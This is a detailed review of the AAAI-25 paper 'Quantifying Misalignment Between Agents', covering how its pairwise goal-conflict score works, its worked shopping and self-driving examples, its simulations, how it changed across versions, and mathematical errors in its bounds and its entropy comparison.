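# "Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents" by Aidan Kierans and co-authors: publication history and reception

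## What does the paper claim, and how does its measure work?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how misaligned a mixed group of people and AI systems is. Their misalignment score is based on the probability that two randomly chosen members of the group have conflicting goals. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI-25, a large annual AI conference, with the subtitle "Towards a Sociotechnical Understanding of Alignment". A sociotechnical approach considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

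Aidan Kierans was a doctoral student in computer science and engineering at the University of Connecticut when the paper came out, according to his homepage. He already had degrees in computer science and philosophy, according to his profile for the Future of Life Institute. His adviser, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, is an assistant professor at the same university and leads its Reducing Information Ecosystem Threats Lab. Avijit Ghosh works on AI policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and is an associate researcher in Dori-Hacohen's lab, according to his biography at ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. Hananel Hazan is a research scientist at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University and works on biologically inspired computing, according to the publisher MDPI's *Author Biographies* page.

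They identify a gap in how misalignment is defined. Most earlier work, they argue, either treated misalignment as a global property of one AI system, often a yes-or-no one, or asked whether a system was aligned with "human values", as if humanity were a single unit. People disagree with each other, so an AI system that suits some of them will not suit others. Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen had already used Facebook to make this point in the 2022 workshop paper *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. Critics call Facebook's recommendation algorithms misaligned with humanity because they spread disinformation, but a Russian propagandist who profits from that spread could reasonably consider them aligned with him. It is therefore more useful to ask whom a system is aligned with, and on what.

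This leads to the paper's main claim, that one can quantify misalignment if one first fixes the group and the subject. In an article that Stuff (2025) republished from The Conversation, Kierans suggests that policymakers could use such measures to assess systems already in use and to set standards for alignment. His example is a self-driving car about to have an accident, where a pedestrian might want it to brake hard while the passenger would rather it swerved.

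### The contention model

The idea of drawing two random members comes from an older model of public controversy. In *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan (2017) argued for asking to which group a topic such as climate change is controversial, rather than whether it is controversial in general. Their model has a population, a topic, and a set of stances on that topic, though a person may hold no stance. "Contention" is the probability that two people drawn at random hold conflicting stances.

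In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, 95.9% of voters in Gibraltar chose to remain in the European Union. The chance that two randomly drawn voters there chose opposite sides is 2 × 0.959 × 0.041, or about 0.08. With only two stances, this chance can't exceed one half, so Jang and colleagues divide it by one half to get a scale from 0 to 1. Gibraltar scores 0.16 on this scale, and the United Kingdom as a whole, where 51.9% voted to leave, scores 1.00.

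Kierans and colleagues keep this structure but replace people with agents, which may be human or AI. They replace topics with problem areas, which are domains of interest such as grocery shopping, and stances with goals within those areas.

| | Contention model | Misalignment measure |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | People | Agents, human or AI |
| Subject | Topic | Problem area |
| What a member holds | A stance, or none | A goal, or none |
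| The random pair | May be the same person twice | Two distinct agents |
| Importance | Share of the group whom the topic affects | A weight for each agent in each problem area |
| Highest value with k equally common, mutually exclusive positions | 1, after rescaling | Close to (k−1)/k in a large group |

The largest change is in how importance is treated. Jang and colleagues added importance because contention alone could not distinguish Brexit from "The Dress", a 2015 photograph that divided internet users over whether a dress was blue and black or white and gold. They estimated importance as a second quantity for the whole population and multiplied contention by it. In the misalignment measure, each agent has its own importance value, so two agents with conflicting goals can care about the matter to different degrees.

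Kierans and colleagues also list varying levels of conflict among their extensions of the model, but this extension is not entirely new. The preprint *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) allowed only conflict or no conflict between two stances, while the general formula in *Modeling Controversy within Populations* already used a probability of conflict instead.

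### Building the score

The first component of the measure is the conflict value $c$, which ranges from 0 for two fully compatible goals to 1 for two mutually exclusive goals. A goal never conflicts with itself. Each agent holds at most one goal per problem area, and an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with no one there.

Let $A$ be the group and $|A|$ the number of agents in it. There are $|A|(|A|-1)$ equally likely ways to draw a first agent and then a different second one. The misalignment in one problem area is the average conflict value over all these draws.

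If all goals in the area are mutually exclusive, the average reduces to counting heads. Write $|A_g|$ for the number of agents who hold goal $g$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{misaligned}) = \frac{\sum_{g'<g} 2\,|A_g|\,|A_{g'}|}{|A|\,(|A|-1)}$$

where the sum runs once over each pair of different goals. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, derive this in an appendix: the product counts the pairs of agents who hold those two goals, and the factor 2 is there because either agent may come up first. Take ten agents of whom six want one thing and four want another. The numerator is 2 × 6 × 4 = 48, the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, and the misalignment is 0.53.

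The same appendix gives the score for a group that splits evenly among $k$ exclusive goals, which is

$$\frac{|A|\,(k-1)}{k\,(|A|-1)}$$

and this approaches $(k-1)/k$ as the group grows. An even split between two goals thus tends to 0.5, between three to 0.67 and between four to 0.75. In very small groups the figure is higher. Two agents who want opposite things score 1, since the only possible pair is a pair in conflict. Kierans and colleagues do not rescale the result as Jang and colleagues did, so a large country split down the middle on a yes-or-no question scores about 0.5 here and 1 in the contention model.

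The importance weight, $w$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an agent cares about a problem area. Without it, every conflict would count fully, even one over something neither agent cares about. For each pair of agents, the measure multiplies the conflict value by the geometric mean of their weights, which is the square root of the weights' product. The geometric mean drops faster than an ordinary average when one agent cares little. With weights of 1 and 0.04, the geometric mean is 0.2 and the ordinary average is 0.52. If either weight is 0, the pair adds nothing to the score, however sharply the goals conflict.

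Finally one takes the plain average over all problem areas. Written out in full, with $P$ for the set of problem areas, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\frac{1}{|A|\,(|A|-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} c(g_p^a, g_p^b)\,\sqrt{w_p^a\, w_p^b}$$

Without the weights, the result is the chance that two agents conflict. The weights reduce it to the extent that the agents are indifferent.

The last step counts each problem area equally because, according to the preprint's appendix, the weights already make some areas matter more than others. An agent's weights may add up to more than 1, so an agent can care strongly about everything. Kierans and colleagues considered requiring the weights to add up to 1 but decided against it, because the score then depended more on the number of problem areas than on what the agents cared about.

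### A worked case: the shop, the customer and the recommender

The published paper applies the formula to two cases. In one, an autonomous vehicle meets a pedestrian. The other is small enough to calculate by hand. It has three agents (a customer, a large retailer, and the AI system that recommends the retailer's products) and two problem areas (groceries and household goods).

In groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the retailer wants to increase its net profits (0.9) and the recommender's goal is to maximise the value of each checkout (1.0). These goals conflict little, since the system suggests familiar items and saves the customer time, and each pair has a conflict value of 0.1. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6), the retailer wants to move inventory (0.7) and the recommender's goal is unchanged (1.0). Late at night,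 the customer buys holiday decorations from the clearance shelf, regrets it and asks for a refund.

| Problem area | Pair | Conflict value | Geometric mean of weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Customer and retailer | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.849 | 0.085 |
| Groceries | Customer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.894 | 0.089 |
| Groceries | Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.949 | 0.095 |
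| Household | Customer and retailer | 0.5 | √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.648 | 0.324 |
| Household | Customer and recommender | 0.9 | √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.775 | 0.697 |
| Household | Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.837 | 0.251 |

There are six ordered ways to pick two of the three agents, but each pair appears twice with the same value, so averaging the three pairs' products is enough. The result is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, and the overall score is their average, 0.26.

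Without the weights, the household figure would be the average of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.57. The customer's weight of 0.6 accounts for most of the reduction from that average. If the customer cared more about resisting impulse purchases, the group's misalignment would rise even though the recommender's behavior stayed the same.

The customer and the recommender contribute 0.089 in groceries and 0.697 in household goods, nearly eight times as much, although the recommender's goal is the same in both. Kierans and colleagues call this the "strange bedfellows" effect, after political enemies who join forces on a single policy. Their workshop paper gives the example of a couple who fight about money but agree on how to bring up their children. Whether such a pair is aligned depends on the problem area. The overall score of 0.26 describes neither the grocery trip nor the late-night purchase,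 so the separate figures are more informative.

### Five simulations

Kierans and colleagues also ran five simulations. In each, a program sets up problem areas, goals and conflict values, then adds agents, each with a goal and a weight in every area. The simulations show how the formula behaves when its inputs change. They use no data on disputes between actual people or AI systems, so they do not test whether a higher score goes with more observed conflict. Jang and colleagues ran that kind of test on the contention model in 2017. They used the model to rank Wikipedia articles by controversy and compared the ranking with existing labels, which marked 1,551 articles as controversial. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, contention combined with importance scored 0.660, slightly higher than an established method, which scored 0.649.

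The first simulation varied the number of problem areas from one to five and the number of agents from 1 to 100. Each area had three mutually exclusive goals, assigned at random, with all weights at the maximum and 100 runs for every data point. Scores fluctuated in small groups and settled as the groups grew, at a level that did not depend on the number of areas. The formula gives that level as two thirds. Kierans and colleagues read this as a sign that larger populations become more predictable. That holds in the simulation because the goals were assigned at random. Any two agents then have a two-in-three chance of holding different goals, whatever the size of the group, so a larger group only reduces the scatter. Populations in which people copy their neighbours' goals, or react against them, may not become more predictable as they grow.

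The second simulation kept four problem areas and varied the number of goals in each from two to five, again with 1 to 100 agents, maximum weights, full conflict and 100 runs per point. Misalignment rose with the number of goals. With $k$ goals per area, the scores converged towards $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five.

The third varied how much one group of agents cared about its goal. The weight for agents who held the first goal in the first problem area rose from 0 to 1, while all other weights stayed at the maximum. Kierans and colleagues tried this with one to four problem areas and with two or four goals in each, at 100 runs per point. The main text gives the number of agents as 1,000, but the figure caption gives it as 100. With two goals and one area, a weight of 0 removes the misalignment entirely, because one side of the only dispute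 no longer cares about it. With four goals, the score is still 0.375, half of the usual 0.75, because the other three groups still disagree with each other. Extra problem areas weaken the effect. With four areas and two goals in each, raising the weight from 0 to 1 increases the overall score only from about 0.375 to 0.5.

For the fourth, they divided 1,000 agents among two to five goals in a single area, with full conflict and full weights. They used a fixed rule with no randomness, varying the share who held the first goal and spreading the rest evenly over the others. Misalignment peaked when all goals were equally common and fell to zero when everyone held the same one. With two goals, a 50–50 split gives 0.5 and a 90–10 split gives 0.18. The peak at an even split is a property of the formula, which the simulation only plots, and Jang and colleagues had already stated this property for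 contention in 2017. In the article in Stuff, Kierans presents the peak as something the team "found" in simulations.

The last simulation used partial conflict. It had 120 agents with random weights between 0.25 and 0.75, one to three problem areas, up to ten goals in each, and 100 runs. Within each area, every pair of goals had the same conflict value, from 0.25 to 1. Scores rose with the number of goals and the level of conflict, but with several areas only the average level mattered. Three areas at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 scored about the same as one area at 0.50. A group with mild conflict in one area and serious conflict in another can therefore get the same overall score as a group with moderate conflict in both.

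## How did the paper get from a 2022 talk to AAAI 2025, and what changed?

Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented the idea on 28 February 2022 at SafeAI, a workshop at that year's AAAI conference. Kierans and colleagues had a poster on the finished paper at AAAI-25 in Philadelphia on 28 February 2025. In between, they wrote two workshop texts and posted three versions on arXiv, a public preprint archive that numbers versions v1, v2 and so on.

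| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | Talk at the SafeAI workshop |
| 2022 | Paper at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference |
| 2023 | Manuscript submitted to STAI 2023, a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI |
| 6 June 2024 | v1 on arXiv |
| 7 September 2024 | v2, with the new subtitle |
| 16 December 2024 | v3 |
| 28 February 2025 | Poster at AAAI-25 |
| 11 April 2025 | Proceedings, volume 39, number 26, pages 27365–27373 |
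| 1 June 2025 | v4 |

Kierans and colleagues published the proceedings paper in the conference's technical track on AI alignment. The talk, both workshop texts and v1 are all titled *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. In v2 the authors added the subtitle "Towards a Sociotechnical Understanding of Alignment".

### The talk and the workshop texts

The 2022 slides describe the work as "in progress" and start from two situations that existing accounts of alignment left unexplained. In one, social media bots spread disinformation for the Russian operatives behind them, against the interests of users in the United States and Ukraine. The other involves the shopping app that became a case study in the published paper. The paper's illustration still has the slides' wording, including "Target's goal: make money" and a customer who doesn't want to fill the house with junk before moving.

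In the slides, Kierans and colleagues treated the recommender app as aligned with the company that built it. In the published version, the recommender is a separate agent, with a conflict value of 0.3 against the retailer in household goods. This fits the story better, since the customer asks for a refund and the retailer has to give one. In the slides, they also suggested that a better recommender would predict the refunds and not recommend those items.

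A backup slide lists the remaining work, which was to apply the model to real or simulated data and to add dimensions such as importance and time. The published paper includes simulations and importance but no time dimension, though one can calculate the score repeatedly and compare the results.

Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen then wrote the NeurIPS workshop paper. It has the definitions and the head-counting formula for mutually exclusive goals, but no importance weights. They said they lacked the space for case studies and simulations, and instead used one-line examples, such as a child who wants Alexa to play "Baby Shark" and a parent who wants anything else. In the abstract, they left "more thorough verification for future work". They also counted corporations and nation-states among the entities whose misalignment the field needed to analyse. The published paper leaves corporations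 and nation-states to future work, although the retailer in its shopping example is a corporation.

The next manuscript is marked "Submitted to: STAI 2023". The workshop was held in London on 9 July 2023, according to STAI CDT's *2023 Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy AI (STAI 23)* (2023), a notice from the doctoral training centre whose students helped organise it. Belardinelli's *Call for papers* (2023) also allowed papers that had already appeared elsewhere, so the earlier NeurIPS paper did not rule out a submission. In the manuscript, Kierans and colleagues thank the anonymous reviewers of both workshops, which suggests that STAI reviewed it, but whether it was accepted is unknown.

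Most of the manuscript repeats the NeurIPS paper. The main addition is an appendix on importance. Its starting point is a pair of agents who agree on four goals out of five. Calling them four-fifths aligned would be wrong if the fifth goal matters most, and anyone could inflate that figure by adding trivial points of agreement. One of the two formulas that the authors tried out is a weighted average. With $I$ for the importance of a goal and $c$ for the conflict value, it is

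$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_j I_i\,I_j\;c(g_i,g_j)}{\sum_i\sum_j I_i\,I_j}$$

Because the earlier formula divides by total importance, only relative importance affects the score. Two agents in complete conflict over everything score 1 whether they care intensely or hardly at all. Kierans and colleagues noticed this weakness and left it for later. The published formula multiplies by the weights without dividing by their total, so agents who care less get a lower score. This solves the problem but makes the score very sensitive to the choice of weights, as the vehicle example below shows.

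### What the preprint added and dropped

Avijit Ghosh joined as second author in v1, which has three case studies, on social media moderation, a shopping recommender and an autonomous vehicle. Its abstract ends by claiming that, with suitably representative data on people's values, engineers could use the model to ensure that their systems learn values maximally aligned with diverse human interests. The model provides no way to do this, because it measures conflict between goals that someone has already identified and contains no method for training a system.

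In v2 the authors dropped the social media case, added simulations and linked to their code. They also made a more modest claim for their approach, that it "could inform the design of more aligned AI systems", and kept that wording in the proceedings. This claim fits the paper's contents much better. There is no evidence that reviewers prompted these changes, and the published acknowledgements mention a research grant but no reviewers.

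### The car and the pedestrian

The vehicle example needed the most correction. In v1, Kierans and colleagues gave a car and a pedestrian a misalignment score of 0.254, although both had the same goals. By the paper's definition, a goal never conflicts with itself, so the score should have been 0. The weights for how much each agent cares about a goal cannot change this, because they only scale existing conflicts.

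In v2 they kept the shared goals but assumed that the two agents conflict over how to avoid an incident. The published example uses a scenario from CARLA, an open simulator for testing self-driving software, in which a car meets an unexpected pedestrian. The example has eight problem areas, one for each kind of event that the CARLA challenge penalises. Kierans and colleagues derived the car's weights from those penalties and estimated the pedestrian's.

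| Problem area | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.704 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.245 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.229 |
| Red light violation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.122 |
| Stop sign violation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Route blockage | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.122 |
| Inappropriate speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
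| Failure to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.122 |
| Average | | | 0.212 |

The authors simulated 1,000 agents and varied the share of cars. Misalignment is highest with 500 cars and 500 pedestrians. Two different agents drawn at random then have a 0.5005 probability of being one car and one pedestrian (2 × 500 × 500 of the 1,000 × 999 ordered draws). If every such pair is in full conflict, the score is 0.5005 × 0.212, or about 0.11. With all weights at 1, it would be about 0.50.

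The weights remove almost four fifths of the misalignment. Kierans and colleagues recognised this and plotted curves with maximum weights to confirm it. Much of the effect comes from averaging one serious matter with seven minor ones. The collision with a pedestrian alone scores 0.35, while the other seven areas average 0.07. Kierans and colleagues had raised a similar problem in the STAI manuscript, where trivial points of agreement obscure an important conflict. Here, the conflict is obscured by matters that one side cares little about.

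One car and one pedestrian in full conflict would score 0.21 with these weights, less than the 0.254 that v1 gave to a pair with identical goals.

Even after the repair, the published table lists one goal per area, held by both agents, while the simulation treats that goal as conflicting with itself. The definition would require two goals per area, such as avoiding the collision by braking and avoiding it by swerving. It is much harder to think of incompatible ways in which a car and a pedestrian might want the car to respect a stop sign. The published case also has no passenger, so it doesn't model the dispute between pedestrian and passenger that Kierans later described in the press.

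### Drawing the same agent twice

A smaller repair was to the formula's denominator. The published score divides by $|A|(|A|-1)$ because the two agents must be different. Allowing the same agent to be drawn twice would give $|A|^2$ ordered draws and lower the score, because an agent paired with itself never produces a conflict.

The NeurIPS paper divides by $n^2$ without specifying how to draw the agents. The STAI manuscript specifies drawing with replacement, which fits $n^2$, although the second of its trial formulas for importance already divides by $n(n-1)$. In v1 the authors switched to drawing without replacement but still divided by $n^2$. The shopping formula printed in v2 also divides by $n^2$, but the scores next to it were calculated with $n(n-1)$.

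| | Groceries | Household goods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the six ordered pairs | 0.538 | 2.544 | |
| Divided by $\lvert A\rvert^2 = 9$ | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Divided by $\lvert A\rvert(\lvert A\rvert-1) = 6$ | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Reported scores | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The denominator in v3 matches the reported scores. The two versions differ by a factor of $(|A|-1)/|A|$, which is two thirds for the three agents in the shopping example but 0.999 for the 1,000 agents in the vehicle simulation. The error therefore mattered to anyone reproducing the shopping example by hand, but hardly at all for large groups.

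The authors missed that the new denominator invalidates their upper bound on the score. With the earlier squared denominator, a group with $k$ mutually exclusive goals could never score above $(k-1)/k$. In a footnote to the NeurIPS paper, they pointed out that the score always stays below 1 and suggested that this might be "a feature rather than a bug". Now that the two agents must be different, evenly split groups exceed $(k-1)/k$. The excess is largest for two opposed agents, who score 1. Yet the proceedings still present $(k-1)/k$ as a ceiling that evenly split groups stay below, and the arXiv appendix calls it an "exclusive upper bound" directly after deriving the exact formula that exceeds it.

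### The comparison with entropy

In the NeurIPS paper, the authors noted that their formula was similar to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and wrote that they believed this was "no coincidence". They added in a footnote that if every agent had to hold a goal, the measure would become "identical to entropy". They repeated both statements in the STAI manuscript and in v1.

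The footnote is wrong. Write $p_i$ for the share of agents who hold goal $i$. If everyone holds exactly one of several mutually exclusive goals, the chance that two random draws with replacement conflict is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

while entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The two are similar in that both are zero when everyone agrees and, for a fixed number of goals, both peak at an even split. But neither is a rescaled version of the other.

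| Split | Chance of conflict | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals, 90–10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Two goals, 50–50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Four goals, even | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Eight goals, even | 0.875 | 3.00 |

Going from a 90–10 split to an even one multiplies the chance of conflict by about 2.8 and entropy by about 2.1. As the number of equally common goals grows, entropy rises without limit, while the chance of conflict approaches 1.

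In v2 the authors corrected the comparison to Gini impurity, the first of the two formulas. Machine-learning researchers use it to measure how mixed a set of labelled examples is, for instance when they build decision trees. The comparison is exact when draws are made with replacement, weights are full and every agent has a goal. With the denominator of v3, the score is Gini impurity multiplied by $|A|/(|A|-1)$. The authors later removed the comparison, and neither entropy nor Gini impurity appears in the proceedings. No other result depended on the comparison, but it gave readers who know Gini impurity a quick way to understand the formula.

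The same passage in the workshop texts and v1 contains another error. It puts the peak of misalignment where each group has size $|G|/|\Omega|$, the number of goals divided by the number of agents, but the correct size is the inverse, $|\Omega|/|G|$. With 100 agents and four goals, each group should have 25 members, but the printed formula gives 0.04.

### The proceedings and the longer arXiv text

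The proceedings paper and the longer arXiv text have the same main formula, shopping scores and simulation results. Most of the differences save space. For the proceedings, the authors merged the two algorithms that set up the simulations into one, left the appendices to arXiv and cut the separate conclusion, which had claimed that the scores "accurately reflect changes in key variables" and provide "a robust tool". They also rewrote the introduction to the case studies. On arXiv, they present the cases as demonstrating the model's "robustness and applicability", while in the proceedings they describe them simply as two practical applications. The shorter text is more accurate because two invented examples can illustrate a model but can't show that it is robust.

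One difference between the longer text and the proceedings version is in the formula for mutually exclusive goals. The longer text adds up pairs from a set that includes the "null goal", the label for agents with no goal in that area. Read literally, this makes such agents conflict with everyone who has a goal, although the paper's own rule is that they conflict with no one. For example, if four of ten agents want one thing, four want another and two have no goal, the correct score is 2 × 4 × 4 / 90, or 0.36. Counting the null goal as a third position doubles it to 0.71. The proceedings formula leaves the null goal out, as the NeurIPS formula did in 2022. The simulations are unaffected because every agent in them has a goal.

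The proceedings version omits the proofs and the full list of assumptions, and links to arXiv for them. The link has no version number, so it opens the newest version. Since 1 June 2025 that has been v4, which the authors posted seven weeks after the proceedings came out.

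## Which limits do the authors admit, and which others does the text show?

The largest gap in the paper is goal elicitation, or finding out which goals a person or an AI system actually holds. Kierans and colleagues left this question open in their 2022 workshop paper, the 2023 manuscript, the preprint and the proceedings. Each time they added that other researchers had made progress on it, citing the same 2021 paper.

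The formula only combines inputs that someone has already supplied, so the score depends on goal elicitation. The shopping example needs six goals, six weights and six conflict values. Kierans and colleagues give no source for any of these inputs, which are therefore only illustrations. The authors say the scores match their intuition that the three agents are better aligned on groceries than on household goods. This match isn't evidence for the formula, because they had already chosen much lower conflict values for groceries.

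The vehicle example is closer to real data, but only in the car's weights. For each infraction, the CARLA challenge multiplies a car's driving score by a coefficient, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. The car's weights are one minus these coefficients. They reflect how heavily the organisers penalise each event, which may differ from the weight a particular driving system has learned to give it. Kierans and colleagues do not explain how they estimated the pedestrian's weights.

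Kierans and colleagues had planned since the 2022 slides to use real data. In the proceedings, they propose applying the model to existing multi-agent simulations, such as DeepMind's Melting Pot and Concordia. That would be easier than testing it on a real dispute, because a simulation's builders can often look up the goals they gave its agents.

Even if every agent reported its goals honestly, their weights might not be comparable, a problem the paper does not mention. The formula multiplies one agent's weight by another's, so a weight of 0.8 has to mean the same strength of concern in a customer as in a recommender. Economists call this the problem of comparing utility between persons. If someone calibrated the recommender's scale differently and gave it weights of 0.25 instead of 1.0, the overall shopping score would drop from 0.26 to 0.16, although no one's goals had changed.

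### What elicitation methods could supply

In his article in Stuff, Kierans writes that surveys can collect data on human values, and that social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, can help interpret them. He calls learning the goals of AI agents "much harder" because large language models are black boxes. Research into their internal workings might help, he writes, but for now it is "impossible to know whether an AI system is truly aligned". This is a large concession because the measure is meant to score mixed groups of people and AI systems.

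The 2021 paper they cite as an example of progress, *Value Alignment Verification* by Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum, answers a narrower question. Brown and colleagues wanted a kind of driver's test, a few questions that would show whether an agent's values match a person's. In the simplest version, the person and the agent each have a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and the agent always acts to get the most reward. Many reward functions lead to the same best behavior. Brown and colleagues worked out the constraints these functions satisfy, so a tester can check those instead of watching the agent in every situation.

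The test passes or fails one agent against one person's values. It doesn't produce a list of goals, and in its simplest version the tester must already know what the person values. A pass might justify a conflict value of 0 for that pair, but a fail would not show whether the value should be 0.3 or 0.9.

More recent methods come closer to what the measure needs. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes. From the answers they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. Larger models had more consistent preferences. One could use such utilities to identify which outcome a model prefers in a problem area, and roughly how strongly. But the utilities only compare outcomes for a single model, so they provide no common scale with people, and a model's answers may differ from how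 it acts.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied behavior instead, analyzing about 300,000 real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and identifying more than 3,000 values that Claude expressed. Many of these depended on the context, which suits a measure that treats each problem area separately. However, how often a value comes up is a poor guide to how much weight the model gives it, and a value such as transparency is too general to be a goal in the paper's sense. Neither method supplies conflict values, so someone would still have to judge how incompatible each pair of goals is.

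### The other stated assumptions

Kierans and colleagues list most of their other assumptions in an appendix to the preprint and reply to some of them.

| Assumption | Authors' reply |
|---|---|
| Each agent has at most one goal per problem area | Split the area into parts |
| An agent with no goal conflicts with no one | Allow such conflicts where persuasion is involved |
| All agents have the same chance of selection | One could change this, but they advise against it |
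| Goals are a snapshot in time | Repeat the measurement and compare |
| Conflict is equally strong in both directions | None |
| Goals do not support each other | None |
| Agents have no power over each other | None |

In the main text they also admit that problem areas are hard to define, especially when areas combine several smaller ones or depend on each other. How the areas are divided affects the score, because every area counts equally. Splitting household goods into decorations and kitchenware, with the same goals, weights and conflict values in both, raises the overall shopping score from 0.26 to 0.31, while splitting groceries in the same way lowers it to 0.20.

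Kierans and colleagues deal with the one-goal rule by splitting problem areas. For a person who would enjoy a cookie but also wants to eat less sugar, they would replace the problem area "eating a cookie" with "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie", so that the person has one goal in each. They hypothesise that such a split is always possible. To decide whether to eat the cookie, one would then combine the two preferences according to their weights. They leave testing both ideas to future work.

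The split can also hide a conflict between two people. Suppose a parent cares only about sugar and a child cares only about enjoying the cookie. If the problem area is the cookie, their goals are mutually exclusive, and with full weights the pair scores 1. After the split, the parent has no goal in one area and the child has none in the other. An agent with no goal conflicts with no one, so the score falls to 0 even though they still disagree about the cookie.

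Kierans and colleagues acknowledge one exception to the no-goal rule. An agent who wants to persuade others may conflict with people who have no goal yet. For such cases, the authors would allow a conflict value between having a goal and having none, and perhaps add goals about other people's goals, such as "Mind my own business". They do not discuss how agents without a goal lower the score. Ten agents split five against five score 0.56. Adding ten agents with no goal lowers the score to 0.13, though the original dispute is unchanged.

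The assumption that every agent is equally likely to be selected may be the most serious of these for AI systems. If one recommender serves 1,000 customers who all share a goal that is mutually exclusive with the recommender's, the score with full weights is 2/1,001, or about 0.002, because nearly every random pair consists of two customers who agree. Counting a separate copy of the recommender for each customer raises the score to 0.50. The paper gives no rule for choosing between these counts.

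Kierans and colleagues note that one could change how the pairs are drawn or artificially scale up part of the population. They don't recommend either, because they see the model's practical value in "aligning AI more fairly". Counting each person once is a reasonable way to treat people fairly, but it works badly when one system affects everyone else in the group. The model also has no term for power, so it treats a retailer, which can usually change its recommender, the same as a customer, who can't.

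Repeating the measurement shows how goals change, but someone still has to decide which moment counts. While buying the decorations, the late-night shopper might describe their goal as finding a bargain, but the next morning they might describe it as avoiding impulse purchases. The first answer would imply little conflict with the recommender, while the second has a conflict value of 0.9 in the published example. The model gives no reason to prefer either answer because, as Kierans and colleagues admit, it doesn't account for whether an agent's actions are good or bad for that agent. In Stuff, Kierans also acknowledges that goals and preferences sometimes don't fully reflect what people want, and says his team is working on ways to align AI to experts in moral philosophy.

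The paper's measure leaves out synergies. Conflict values cannot go below 0, so two agents who actively help each other score the same as two who merely stay out of each other's way.

### An upper bound that small groups exceed

Some of the paper's limits are mathematical errors, and the two main ones also appear in the proceedings version. The first is the supposed upper bound of $(k-1)/k$ for evenly split groups, which stopped being valid when Kierans and colleagues required the two agents to be different. Their proof in the preprint's appendix correctly finds that the score tends to $(k-1)/k$ as the number of agents grows without limit. But the score approaches this value from above, so $(k-1)/k$ is a lower bound for evenly split groups.

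| Evenly split group | Claimed ceiling | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 goals | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 agents, 2 goals | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 agents, 2 goals | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 agents, 5 goals | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 agents, 2 goals | 0.50 | 0.5005 |

In the proceedings, Kierans and colleagues cite three of their simulations as "experimental confirmation" of the bound. Two of them assign goals at random, which makes the average over many runs $(k-1)/k$ for any group of two or more agents. Single runs land above or below that average. With two agents and one problem area, every run scores either 0 or 1. The third simulation has 1,000 agents, so for two goals it exceeds the bound by only 0.0005, too little to see on a graph.

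The error is harmless for large populations but misleading for small ones, including the paper's own shopping example. With three agents and three goals, the supposed maximum is 0.67, so the unweighted household score of 0.57 looks close to the worst possible, although the real maximum is 1.

### What happens when one side stops caring

The other error is in the account of the weight simulation. Kierans and colleagues write that reducing one goal group's weight to zero "effectively eliminates misalignment" in that problem area. This is true only with two goals. In a large group that splits evenly among $k$ goals, the score that remains is

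$$\frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{k^2}$$

| Number of goals | All weights at 1 | One group's weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The paper's graph shows the correct result for four goals, and the same paragraph mentions that the four-goal curves start higher. The mistake is therefore in the wording, not the simulation. The preprint has the same sentence.

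The sentence is correct in the two-goal case, but that case raises a more serious issue for AI safety. In the vehicle example, the problem area of pedestrian collisions scores 0.35 when cars and pedestrians are equally common. If the car gave these collisions a weight of 0, the score would also be 0. Kierans and colleagues describe a score of 0 as "perfect alignment", but a car that is indifferent to hitting people is not aligned with pedestrians in any ordinary sense.

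An analyst could avoid this result by giving the car another goal in the same area, such as arriving quickly, and weighting it heavily so that the conflict counts. But the analyst would have to recognise the danger beforehand and describe indifference as a competing goal.

### Ten factions or two camps

A high score also doesn't mean that a group is polarized. A large population split into ten equal factions with mutually exclusive goals scores about 0.9. If those factions formed two opposed alliances of five, and the goals within each alliance became compatible, the score would fall to about 0.5, even though many people would consider two large opposing camps more dangerous.

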